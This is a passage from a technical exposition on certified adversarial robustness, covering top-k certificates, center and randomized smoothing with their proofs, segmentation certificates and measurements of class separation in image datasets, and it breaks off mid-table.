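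With one Lipschitz constant per pair of labels, we can adapt the certificate by taking the smallest radius over only the labels to which a change matters. In the earlier case with scores 1 + 3u, 4v and 4u, the radius at the origin was 0.2 because of label 2. If only a change to label 3 matters, the radius is 1.

Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, measured how far attacks move labels within a hierarchy of a large image dataset. Gradually introducing the levels of the hierarchy during training reduced the average severity by 0.17 and raised robustness by 1.85%. Both improvements were measured against particular attacks, so they are not certified guarantees.

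### Certifying a set of labels

A satellite image of a road beside a river could reasonably be labeled "highway" or "river", and it may not matter if an attacker can choose between them. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) define guarantees for such cases. Let Tₖ(x) be the set of the k labels with the highest scores at x.

- A classifier is *top-k robust* at x within ε if Tₖ(x′) = Tₖ(x) for every x′ within ε of x.
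- It is *relaxed top-K robust* if it is top-k robust for at least one k from 1 to K.
- It is *affinity robust* if it is top-k robust for some k for which Tₖ(x) lies inside one of several sets chosen in advance, called affinity sets.

A point can be robust in the ordinary sense without being top-k robust for a fixed k. With scores of 3, 1 and 0.9, the top label may be safe while the second and third can change places, which changes the top-2 set. Relaxed top-k robustness is weaker than ordinary robustness, because k = 1 is always among the choices. As printed, the definitions of relaxed and affinity robustness let k depend on x′, so there might be no single set that stays the same throughout the ball. Leino and Fredrikson's proof establishes the stronger version given here.

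The certificate compares every label inside the set with every label outside it. Let L_ji be the Lipschitz constant of F_j − F_i. The set Tₖ(x) stays the same at every distance below

the smallest value, over all j in Tₖ(x) and all i outside it, of (F_j(x) − F_i(x)) / L_ji.

Below that distance, no label outside the set can score higher than one inside it, although the labels inside may change order. Suppose the scores are 3.0 for highway, 2.8 for river, 1.2 for pasture and 1.0 for forest, and every L_ji is 2. The radius is 0.1 for the top label, 0.8 for the top two and 0.1 for the top three. At ε = 0.5, ordinary certification fails, but relaxed top-3 certification guarantees that the label will be highway or river. Affinity certification gives the same guarantee if some affinity set contains both labels.

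None of this requires the true label. Leino and Fredrikson contrast it with an earlier method by Jia and colleagues, which checks that the true label stays among the top k and so can't certify an input whose true label is unknown.

They trained networks that abstain when they can't certify the chosen property, and tested them at an ℓ2 distance of 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite images of ten types of land use. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, and Tiny-ImageNet also has many closely related classes. For the relaxed properties, certified accuracy is the share of test images whose true label is in the certified set.

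| Data | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | One label | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | May mix with highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | May also mix with the two crop classes | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | One label | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Within one of the 20 groups | 32.3% | 59.9% |
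| Tiny-ImageNet | One label | 21.0% | 63.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Part of the gain comes from the test being easier, since a set of five labels is more likely than one label to contain the right answer. But Leino and Fredrikson found that about 80% of the certified images on EuroSAT and CIFAR-100 still received a guarantee for a single label.

Training for the relaxed goal itself also seems to help. The top-5 network for CIFAR-100 gave a single-label guarantee to 5% of the images that the ordinary network had rejected. Of the images it certified, 22% had sets containing labels from more than one group. Rejecting those images would have raised its rejection rate by almost 10 percentage points, but the network trained to keep its sets within groups had a rejection rate only 3.7 points higher.

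Affinity sets can also represent an order. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises "hard left", "left", "clear of conflict", "right" or "hard right". Leino and Fredrikson used each pair of neighbouring advisories as an affinity set. This is stricter than the bound for grades on a line with L · e = 1, which would let "left" change to both of its neighbours within the same ball.

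On artificial data labelled by a public ACAS Xu network, a separate network with a Lipschitz check was correct and certified on 74.9% of inputs at a distance of 0.01, and it rejected 19.5%. The Lipschitz check takes milliseconds for a whole batch, whereas a formal method by Gopinath and colleagues took an average of 7.6 hours for each input it certified and timed out after 12 hours on 16% of inputs. The failure rates are not directly comparable because the formal method looked for the largest safe radius.

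### Outputs with a distance of their own

A face detector's box or an image restorer's picture rarely stays exactly the same when the input changes, so a guarantee has to limit how much the output changes. A Lipschitz constant would set such a limit, but most of these models have no useful known constant, and a detector's box can disappear.

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, show how to make any model more stable. The new model runs the original on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs.

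Let c(x) be this centre, and suppose that the ball of radius R around c(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs at every x′ within ε of x, including x itself. Then c(x′) is at most 2R from c(x). The smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs at x′ has a radius of at most R, because the ball around c(x) also contains at least half of them. The two balls share a point, because one contains at least half of the outputs and the other contains more than half. The bound then follows from the triangle inequality.

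We can find R without checking every x′. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a known bound shows that the ball contains more than half of the outputs at x′ if it contains a large enough share of those at x. The required share is 84% for ε = σ and 97.7% for ε = 2σ.

Finding the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete for some distances. Kumar and Goldstein instead choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which at most doubles the ball's radius and raises the bound from 2R to 3R. Because they work from samples, the guarantee holds with 99% probability.

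In the face detection experiment, the distance between two boxes was 1 minus their overlap, which is the shared area divided by the total area the boxes cover. With ε = 2σ, the median certified distance over fifty images stayed below 0.2 for ℓ2 disturbances up to 0.5. So for at least half of those images, the box for a disturbed image overlaps the original box by at least 80%. Each input took one to three minutes across all the experiments.

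The method also works for distances that satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor, but the bound is weaker. For a measure of how similar two pictures look to people, the factor of 3 becomes 10.

### Images with a label for every pixel

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a label, such as "road" or "person". If a guarantee required every label to hold, a single uncertain pixel could reduce the certified radius to almost nothing. A more useful guarantee limits the share of labels that can change.

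*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* derives this limit from the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. In ℓ2, pixel i has the usual radius Rᵢ, its margin divided by √2 · L. The scores of all the pixels form one long vector, which moves by at most Lε. To change pixel i, its part of the vector has to move by at least L · Rᵢ. Different pixels have different parts, so the squares of these movements add up, and any set of pixels that change together satisfies

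the sum of Rᵢ² over the changed pixels ≤ ε².

To find the largest possible number of changes, we sort the pixels by radius, from smallest to largest, and add up the squares of the radii, stopping before the total exceeds ε². With radii of 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.2 and ε = 0.1, ε² is 0.01. The first two squares add up to 0.0085 and the first three to 0.0149, so at most two labels can change together, although three of the pixels have radii below 0.1. Changing three requires a disturbance of at least √0.0149, or about 0.122.

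This calculation bounds the accuracy under attack if we give mislabelled pixels a radius of zero. We can also use the network's own labels as the reference, in which case it bounds how many of those labels can change. The second bound doesn't need true labels, so we can compute it in deployment.

The paper also gives a formula for how large a disturbance must be to push accuracy below a level γ. Accuracy falls below γ when more than a share 1 − γ of the pixels are wrong, but the printed formula uses a share γ. With 100 pixels and γ = 0.9, it adds up 90 squares when 11 are enough, so the radius it gives can be too large.

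The table compares the Lipschitz certificate with SegCertify on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. SegCertify, a method by Fischer and colleagues, labels many noisy copies of the image and abstains on pixels without a clear winner. Abstentions count as errors.

| ℓ2 distance | Lipschitz, certified pixels | Time | SegCertify, certified pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s | 83.1% | 62 s |
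| 0.17 | 77.3% | 0.1 s | 84.8% | 63 s |

SegCertify used an unconstrained network and was tested on only 100 images. When both methods certified the same Lipschitz network on photographs of pets, SegCertify did better only with more than 1,000 noisy copies per image. The distances are small for images of this size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a disturbance of length 0.1 spread evenly over a 1024-by-1024 colour image changes each value by about a seventieth of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

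Grouping labels reduces SegCertify's abstentions. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) certify a pixel as "vehicle" if its label varies between "car" and "truck" under noise. They use a separate batch of noisy copies to choose how coarse each pixel's label should be, because reusing the copies from the certification test would invalidate the test. At a radius of 0.22, abstentions fell from 14% to 10% of pixels on Cityscapes and from 28% to 18% on COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes.

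Coarse labels are less informative, so Anani and colleagues give less credit for them. With 19 classes, a correct label that covers four of them scores 1 − log 4 / log 19, or about 0.53 of a point. The gain on this measure was small, from 0.81 to 0.83 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff.

An average over all pixels can hide the mistakes that matter most. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* also bounds the overlap on Cityscapes between the pixels the network labels "person" and the pixels that show people. The overlap is 47% without a disturbance, but the guaranteed minimum is 32% at a distance of 0.01 and under 4% at 0.1.

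The same problem arises with polyps in images from inside the bowel. The certificate guarantees only that the network misses at most 61% of the polyp pixels at a distance of 0.1, and at most 87% at 0.3. The true worst case may be better, because the bound again allows for scores that no nearby image produces. On the pet photographs, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under the strongest attacks grew with the size of the disturbance.

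## Smoothing a classifier instead of extending its labels

Computing the distance score map of a trained network is about as hard as complete verification. Randomised smoothing avoids this computation by replacing the classifier with a new one, which labels many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. The probabilities of the labels under noise give Lipschitz scores for any base classifier, but the new classifier's labels may differ from the old ones. (Center smoothing is a relative of this method for outputs such as boxes and pictures.)

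### Averaging the label codes

Let f be the base classifier, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For each label i, define

pᵢ(x) = the probability that f gives label i to x plus noise.

The vector of these probabilities is the average of the one-hot codes over the noise. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest pᵢ(x). For the step function, the probability of the label +1 at x is Φ(x/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most t. Averaging turns the jump into an S-shaped curve with a maximum slope of 1/(σ√(2π)), about 0.4/σ.

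No base classifier can produce a steeper slope than this in ℓ2. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a constant twice as large because their proof allows functions with values between −1 and 1, while a probability lies between 0 and 1. With the smaller constant, the bound with one constant per score certifies a radius of about 1.25σ times the lead p_A − p_B of the winning label A over the runner-up B. The certified radius therefore never exceeds about 1.25σ, even if the vote is almost unanimous.

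### The inverse-normal lemma

A second lemma of Salman and colleagues removes this ceiling by stretching the scores near 0 and 1. For any measurable classifier, which in practice means any classifier at all, the score

Gᵢ(x) = Φ⁻¹(pᵢ(x))

has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in ℓ2. The inverse Φ⁻¹ sends 0.5 to 0, 0.84 to about 1 and 0.977 to about 2, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

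To prove the lemma, let the noise be σZ, where Z is a standard normal vector, and let u be a unit vector. The slope of pᵢ at x in the direction u is 1/σ times the average of a quantity that equals Z · u when f gives x + σZ the label i and 0 otherwise. Among base classifiers with pᵢ(x) = p, the average is largest for the one that assigns label i where Z · u is largest, which is the half-space Z · u ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). For any other arrangement, moving some of the label from a place with a lower Z · u to an equally probable place with a higher one would raise the average.

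For the half-space, the average is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the normal density. By the chain rule, the slope of Gᵢ is the slope of pᵢ divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The two factors of φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) cancel, so the slope of Gᵢ is at most 1/σ.

The proof requires only that the probabilities exist for f, so it applies even to Liu and Hansen's function that reverses the step function's labels on all irrational numbers. Smoothing turns this function into the reversed step function, with a score of |x|/σ for the winning label, and so changes the label of every rational input except 0.

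### The certified radius

Each score has a constant of at most 1/σ, so the lead G_A − G_B shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. The smoothed label therefore holds within

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) first proved this formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, by showing that the worst base classifier for a given disturbance is again a half-space. They also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that for any disturbance longer than R, some base classifier has the same p_A and p_B at x but a different smoothed label after the disturbance.

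With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If p_A is 0.99, the radius is 2.33σ, compared with 1.23σ when it is computed from the probabilities without applying Φ⁻¹.

### Half-spaces, strips and balls

Suppose the base classifier gives one label on each side of a flat boundary, and x lies at distance t from it. Only noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, so p_A is Φ(t/σ) and the certified radius is σ · t/σ = t, the exact distance to the boundary for every σ. Smoothing changes no labels in this case, and σ times its score is the signed distance to the boundary, so the two constructions coincide.

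Smoothing and the distance score map give different results when a region has two sides. Suppose a strip of width σ has label 1 and everything outside it has label 2. After noise is added, a point at the centre of the strip stays inside with probability 0.383, the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −½ and ½. Label 2 therefore has probability 0.617 at the centre. Label 1 is less probable everywhere else, so the smoothed classifier never returns it. At the centre, the smoothing formula certifies label 2 within a radius of 0.30σ, while the distance score map keeps label 1 with a certified radius of σ/2.

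The table shows what happens to a strip of width 1 as the noise grows. Distance scores certify a radius of 0.5 at the strip's centre in every row.

| Noise σ | Probability of label 1 at the centre | Half-width of the strip after smoothing | Radius certified for label 1 at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.683 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.383 | None | None |

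The strip disappears from the smoothed classifier once σ exceeds about 0.74 times the strip's width. As σ grows towards that value, the certified radius shrinks faster than the strip does, because the formula has to allow for a base classifier whose region for the label is a half-space. The strip can survive a larger σ if the regions on either side of it have different labels. For a strip of width σ, each outer label then has probability 0.309 at the centre and label 1 wins with 0.383, but its certified radius there is only 0.10σ.

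Smoothing erases a region more easily when the region is bounded in many directions. In d dimensions the noise typically has length σ√d, so most noisy samples drawn around the centre of a ball of radius R fall outside it once σ is much above R/√d. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) calculate that with two labels, a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. The distance score at the centre is 1 in both cases.

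They also looked for the effect in CIFAR-10 photographs. For base classifiers that had never seen noisy images, smoothing with σ = 0.5 reduced accuracy to zero on more than three quarters of the classes. Training on noisy images helped, but accuracy on the worst class still fell from 68% at σ = 0.12 to 21% at σ = 1, while accuracy on the best class fell from 93% to 73%. With misclassified images counted as having radius zero, the average certified radius rose from 0.28 at σ = 0.12 to 0.51 at σ = 0.5, then dropped to 0.32 at σ = 3. The average over correctly labelled images alone kept rising, to 1.80, so it hides the loss of accuracy.

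### What each method needs

The table compares the distance score map with Gaussian smoothing and with a network whose Lipschitz constant we know in advance.

| | Distance score map | Gaussian smoothing | Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Those of the base classifier, except perhaps on the boundary | May differ from the base classifier's | The network's own |
| Knowledge needed | Distance to the decision boundary | Labels of noisy inputs | A bound on the network's constant |
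| Guarantee | Deterministic | Holds with a chosen probability | Deterministic |
| Cost per input | As hard as complete verification for general networks | Often 100,000 runs of the base classifier | One run |

Smoothing can treat the base classifier as a black box, which made it practical for large networks early on. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no other certified defence that worked on full-resolution ImageNet photographs. Their classifiers reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. Salman and colleagues raised the accuracy at 0.5 to 56% by training on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

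The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a useful radius requires one that labels noisy images consistently. Cohen and colleagues point out that natural images and their noisy versions hardly overlap in high dimensions, so ordinary training does little to determine the labels that smoothing uses. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply when the base classifier is trained without noise. Engineers can therefore apply smoothing to an existing network, but they usually have to retrain it with noise first.

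The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) stresses this in a comparison on text, where the distance between two sentences is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. Its smoothing baseline had clearly lower accuracy on undisturbed text than a Lipschitz classifier, but it certified more of the film reviews in one dataset at every setting tested. The gain from changing the labels can therefore outweigh the loss.

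### The price of sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues guess the winning label from 100 noisy copies of the image, then use 100,000 new copies to compute a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying 10,000 images this way could produce about ten false certificates on average. Each certificate for an ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

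Sampling also limits the radius we can certify. If all n copies get the same label and the allowed failure probability is α, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the largest radius we can certify is about 3.8σ, even if the base classifier is constant. A radius of 5σ would need about 24 million copies. For the strip of width 1, reducing σ to 0.1 preserves nearly all the labels and brings the exact radius at the centre to 0.49, but with 100,000 copies we could certify a radius of only 0.38.

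Returning a label without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions by moving the input to where the vote is nearly tied, and may be able to do so within the certified radius.

Cohen and colleagues save samples by replacing p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. This gives no radius when p_A is at most one half, as happens at the centre of the strip with three labels. Bounding every label separately avoids the problem, but it divides the allowed failure probability among 1,000 labels on ImageNet. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, group the unlikely labels, which usually leaves only three to five bounds to estimate.

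### Exact smoothing for ℓ1

A different kind of noise makes the average computable for disturbances measured in ℓ1. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) draw a threshold for each pixel uniformly between 0 and 2λ, with λ at least ½ in the simplest case. A threshold below 1 splits the range from 0 to 1 into two parts, and the pixel takes the midpoint of the part it was in. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a pixel value of 0.25 becomes 0.3 and a value of 0.7 becomes 0.8. If the threshold is above 1, the pixel becomes ½.

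Two images can produce different noisy versions only if, at some pixel, the threshold falls between their values. For pixel i this has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ), where δᵢ is the difference between the values. The probability that it happens at any pixel is at most the sum, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). Since each noisy image contributes a score between 0 and 1, every average score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(2λ) in ℓ1. The certified radius is then λ times the top score's lead over the runner-up, with no need for Φ⁻¹.

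Adding up the probabilities in this way is valid even if the thresholds depend on each other. Levine and Feizi therefore derive every threshold from one random number by adding a fixed offset for each pixel and wrapping around at 2λ. When pixel values lie on the usual 256 levels, the random number can be limited to 2λ · 255 values, so they can run the classifier once for each value and compute the average exactly. At their highest noise level, λ is about 6.06, and this takes 3,091 runs.

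This shortcut does not work with ordinary additive noise. Suppose a base classifier returns 1 if the first coordinate of its input exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Adding the same random number to both coordinates never changes the result, so the points (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), which are 0.4 apart in ℓ1, have average scores of 1 and 0. If the two coordinates had received independent uniform noise between −½ and ½, the average scores would have differed by at most 0.4.

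On CIFAR-10, the deterministic method certified 36% of test images at an ℓ1 distance of 4, compared with 27% for random uniform noise. At the highest noise level, it took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 for random noise. But the method still changes labels, and the classifier that reached 36% was right on only 55% of undisturbed images. The norm matters when comparing these figures with those for Gaussian noise, because an ℓ1 radius of 4 on these images guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.07. Levine and Feizi leave open whether a similar method exists for other norms.

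### Smoothing a Lipschitz model

A known Lipschitz constant for the base model can reduce the number of samples that smoothing needs. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, average the model's scores instead of its votes. If a score has Lipschitz constant L, its variance under the noise is at most σ²L². With L = 1 and σ = 0.25, this bound is 0.0625, a quarter of the variance of an evenly split vote, so a quarter of the samples are enough for the same standard error. However, the top class can lead by less in averaged scores than in averaged votes, so the gain depends on how the model turns its outputs into probabilities.

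The Lipschitz constant can also improve the radius. In the inverse-normal lemma, the worst base classifier jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a half-space, but a score with constant L must rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of at least 1/L. Delattre and colleagues (2025) replace the jump with a ramp of this width and obtain a smaller local constant for Φ⁻¹ of the average. In their example with L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the constant where the average is one half drops from 8.3 to 7.0, which makes small radii there about 18% larger. The gain almost disappears when the model is confident.

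Delattre and colleagues ran their experiment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. The adjusted radii brought certified accuracy closer to the accuracy measured under attack. But the researchers only estimated the slopes, by gradient ascent, and say the radii do not guarantee robustness.

Their formula for several labels can also give a larger radius than the Lipschitz property alone supports. It averages Φ⁻¹(p_A)/L_A and −Φ⁻¹(p_B)/L_B, where L_A and L_B are the local Lipschitz constants of the two transformed scores. The Lipschitz property alone supports only (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/(L_A + L_B). For transformed scores of 1 and −1 with constants 1 and 0.5, their formula gives a radius of 1.5, while the supported radius is about 1.33.

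A valid certificate needs an upper bound on L, and whether a useful bound exists depends on the base network. The table gives Delattre and colleagues' local estimates and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is an upper bound.

| Network | Noise in training | Estimated local constant | Product of layer constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | None | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
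| ResNet-110 | None | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion |

For the noise-trained LiResNet, using the product bound of 6 in the formula would still enlarge small radii by about 8% where the average is one half. For ResNet-110, an ordinary network, the product is so large that the ramp is practically a jump, so the radius is the same as without the Lipschitz assumption.

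## How far apart real classes are

An extension from examples certifies a radius of at most half the separation. It is therefore useful only if the distance between examples with different labels is more than twice the size of the disturbances we want to withstand. We have to measure the data to find out whether it is.

### Measured separation

By 2020, researchers had repeatedly found that training a network to resist attacks lowered its accuracy. Some suspected that this was inevitable, which would make sense if real classes overlap or nearly touch. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether they do in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, the house-number digits of SVHN, and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine classes. For every training and test image, they used exact search to find the nearest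 training image with a different label. As a control, they repeated the search with randomly assigned labels. All distances in the table are in ℓ∞.

| | Usual disturbance | Closest training pair | Half of that | Closest test and training pair | Closest training pair, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
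| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

Half the separation exceeds the usual disturbance on every dataset, by a factor of 1.5 on SVHN and 18 on Restricted ImageNet.

Two of these figures depend on leaving out a few images. Yang and colleagues left out three of the 73,257 SVHN training examples because one image occurs twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another is clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet they left out two very noisy images and three pairs of duplicates, each with one copy labelled "cat" and the other "dog". With the duplicates included, the separation is zero and no score can match all the labels.

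Later measurements agree. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), Siedel, Vock and colleagues pooled the training and test images of CIFAR-10 and again found a separation of 0.212, or 54 steps on the 256-level scale. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that classes in Tiny ImageNet are typically well separated in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and remain so after a network has turned the images into features. It found four duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 images.

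These figures are less impressive than they look, because random labels on CIFAR-10 still leave a separation of 0.125, twice the 0.062 that the usual disturbance requires. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image is also nearly the same with true labels (0.479) as with random ones (0.476). With ten random labels, the nearest differently labelled image is usually the nearest image overall, so the nearest photograph of another class is, on average, barely farther away than the nearest photograph of any class. Classes seem to be separated mostly because any two photographs differ a lot in at least one pixel. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) makes the related point that an image can be far from every other class and also far from the rest of its own.

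### What separation guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every one of them correctly and keeps each label the same when the input moves by less than r. The proof uses the distance scores of Kontorovich and Weiss, computed from whole classes instead of examples.

The theorem covers every input that can occur, but the separation was measured only on samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none. But on CIFAR-10, the same theorem applied to the sample also implies that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists for random labels. Separation of a sample shows that a robust classifier for those images exists, but it does not show whether anyone could find it without already knowing the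 labels.

Their experiments fit this reading. When they trained networks on the test images as well, accuracy under attack reached at least 99.9% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, so ordinary networks can represent such classifiers. The table shows the very different results on CIFAR-10 without the test images, for ordinary training, training on attacked images, and TRADES, which penalises a network when an attack changes its output. The slopes estimate how fast the outputs change near test images.

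| Training on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Under attack, test | Under attack, training images | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| On attacked images | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 78.8% | 8 |

The robust methods made the networks much less steep, but the networks worked well only on the training images, not on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap, though mostly by worsening performance on the training images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent. They add that a well-known theoretical example of an unavoidable trade-off, from Tsipras and colleagues, uses classes that overlap.

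Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found the same pattern using certificates instead of attacks. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images at an ℓ2 distance of 1, but did much worse on test images at every distance. The training result also implies that nearly all differently labelled training images are more than 2 apart in ℓ2, because the certified balls of radius 1 around two such images cannot share a point.

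To find which differences between images indicate the class, they also sorted the directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them. The top 16 directions hold about 72% of the variance, and a network with Lipschitz constant 1 using only these reached 97% certified accuracy on the training images. But an ordinary network using the same directions classified only 43% of test images correctly. The directions after the top 512 hold about 2% of the variance, and an ordinary network using only those classified about 85% of test images correctly. So the large differences are enough to separate the training images but generalise poorly to new ones, and many of the differences that do generalise are small enough for a disturbance to erase.

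### Whether the gap shrinks with more data

Liu and Hansen object to this assumption of a fixed separation 2r, because another example can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it. If the classes meet at a boundary, this distance tends to zero as data accumulate, and the Lipschitz constant of any score that matches the codes grows without limit.

The step function shows how fast this can happen. If we draw n inputs at random between −1 and 1, the nearest input on each side of the jump is on average about 2/n away, so the gap between the two is about 4/n. With codes −1 and +1, the Lipschitz constant is then about n/2, which is 50 for 100 examples and 5,000 for 10,000.

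Liu and Hansen argue the point without measuring it, and the available data can't settle it. Adding CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images to its 50,000 training images left the separation between classes at 54/255. But the closest pair of images from different classes among all 60,000 has a 69% chance of being in a random 50,000, so no change was likely even if the separation would keep shrinking with more images.

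The gap between the closest oppositely labelled examples shrinks more slowly with added data when the inputs have many dimensions. Suppose the inputs vary freely in d dimensions and two classes meet at a smooth boundary. Among n examples, the expected number of oppositely labelled pairs within a small distance s grows in proportion to n² · s^(d+1). The factor s^d comes from the two points being close together, and the extra s comes from their being close to the boundary. Halving the gap therefore takes about 2^((d+1)/2) times as many examples, which is twice as many for d = 1 and about 1,450 times as many for d = 20. The gap can therefore look stable in every dataset we can collect even if the classes touch.

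The objection rules out a fixed certified radius at every example, but it does not affect distance scores, whose Lipschitz constant does not depend on the gap between classes.

### Classes concentrated on small sets

One could reply that real images fill only a tiny part of pixel space. If the classes occupy thin sets with empty space between them, the smallest distance between examples of different classes falls towards a positive limit as more examples are added, and the Lipschitz constant stays finite.

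Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that robustness does require some concentration of this kind. Scale the inputs, with n coordinates each, to fit in a ball of radius 1. Suppose the probability that a classifier errs somewhere within ℓ2 distance ε of an input is at most δ. Then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set with volume at most

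C · e^(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier gives that label. The reason is that robustly labelled inputs lie at least ε inside their region, and in high dimensions almost all the volume of a region is near its surface.

Requiring each class to concentrate on a set of small volume is a weaker condition than it sounds. In 784 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 has less than 10⁻³⁵ of the volume of a ball of radius 1, yet it is not thin in any direction. Concentration also does not guarantee that classes are far apart, since two classes could concentrate on the same small set.

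Pal and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. At least 1 − δ of each class's probability must lie in a set assigned to that class, and at most γ of it may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. There is then a classifier that is robust at distance ε with an error of at most δ + γ. It gives each label to all points within ε of that class's set, except where these regions overlap. When δ and γ are both zero, the property is essentially that the classes are separated.

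One of their examples suggests a better reply to Liu and Hansen than the one about empty space. In a cube with coordinates between −1 and 1, one class fills a very thin slab around the plane where the first coordinate is 0, and the other fills a thin slab around the plane where the second is 0. Both sets are nearly flat, but they cross, so the separation is zero and a large enough sample will contain pairs from opposite classes as close as we like. Still, if the slabs' thickness is negligible, the error at distance ε is at most about 2ε, or 2% at a distance of 0.01. The error is small because few inputs lie near the crossing, even though the classes' low dimension does not keep them apart.

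It is not known whether natural images have the stronger property, concentration. Pal and colleagues infer that natural images might be concentrated because people can classify them robustly, so the inference depends on how robustly people actually classify them.

### Labels that are stable and wrong

A certified ball can contain images that belong to another class, and the certificate then guarantees the wrong label for those images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a classifier that rounds every pixel of a digit to black or white before classifying it. Hardly any change of less than 0.5 per pixel affects its output. But the rounding also removes grey strokes that turn a 1 into a 4 for any human reader, so the classifier still outputs 1.

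They then used a program to look for such changes systematically. For each test digit, it searched the training digits of other classes for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and moved the test digit towards that match. Forty people labelled the results. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) extended the study in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, with larger changes and images that one of them altered by hand.

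| Change to the digit | Share of images whose human label changed |
|---|---|
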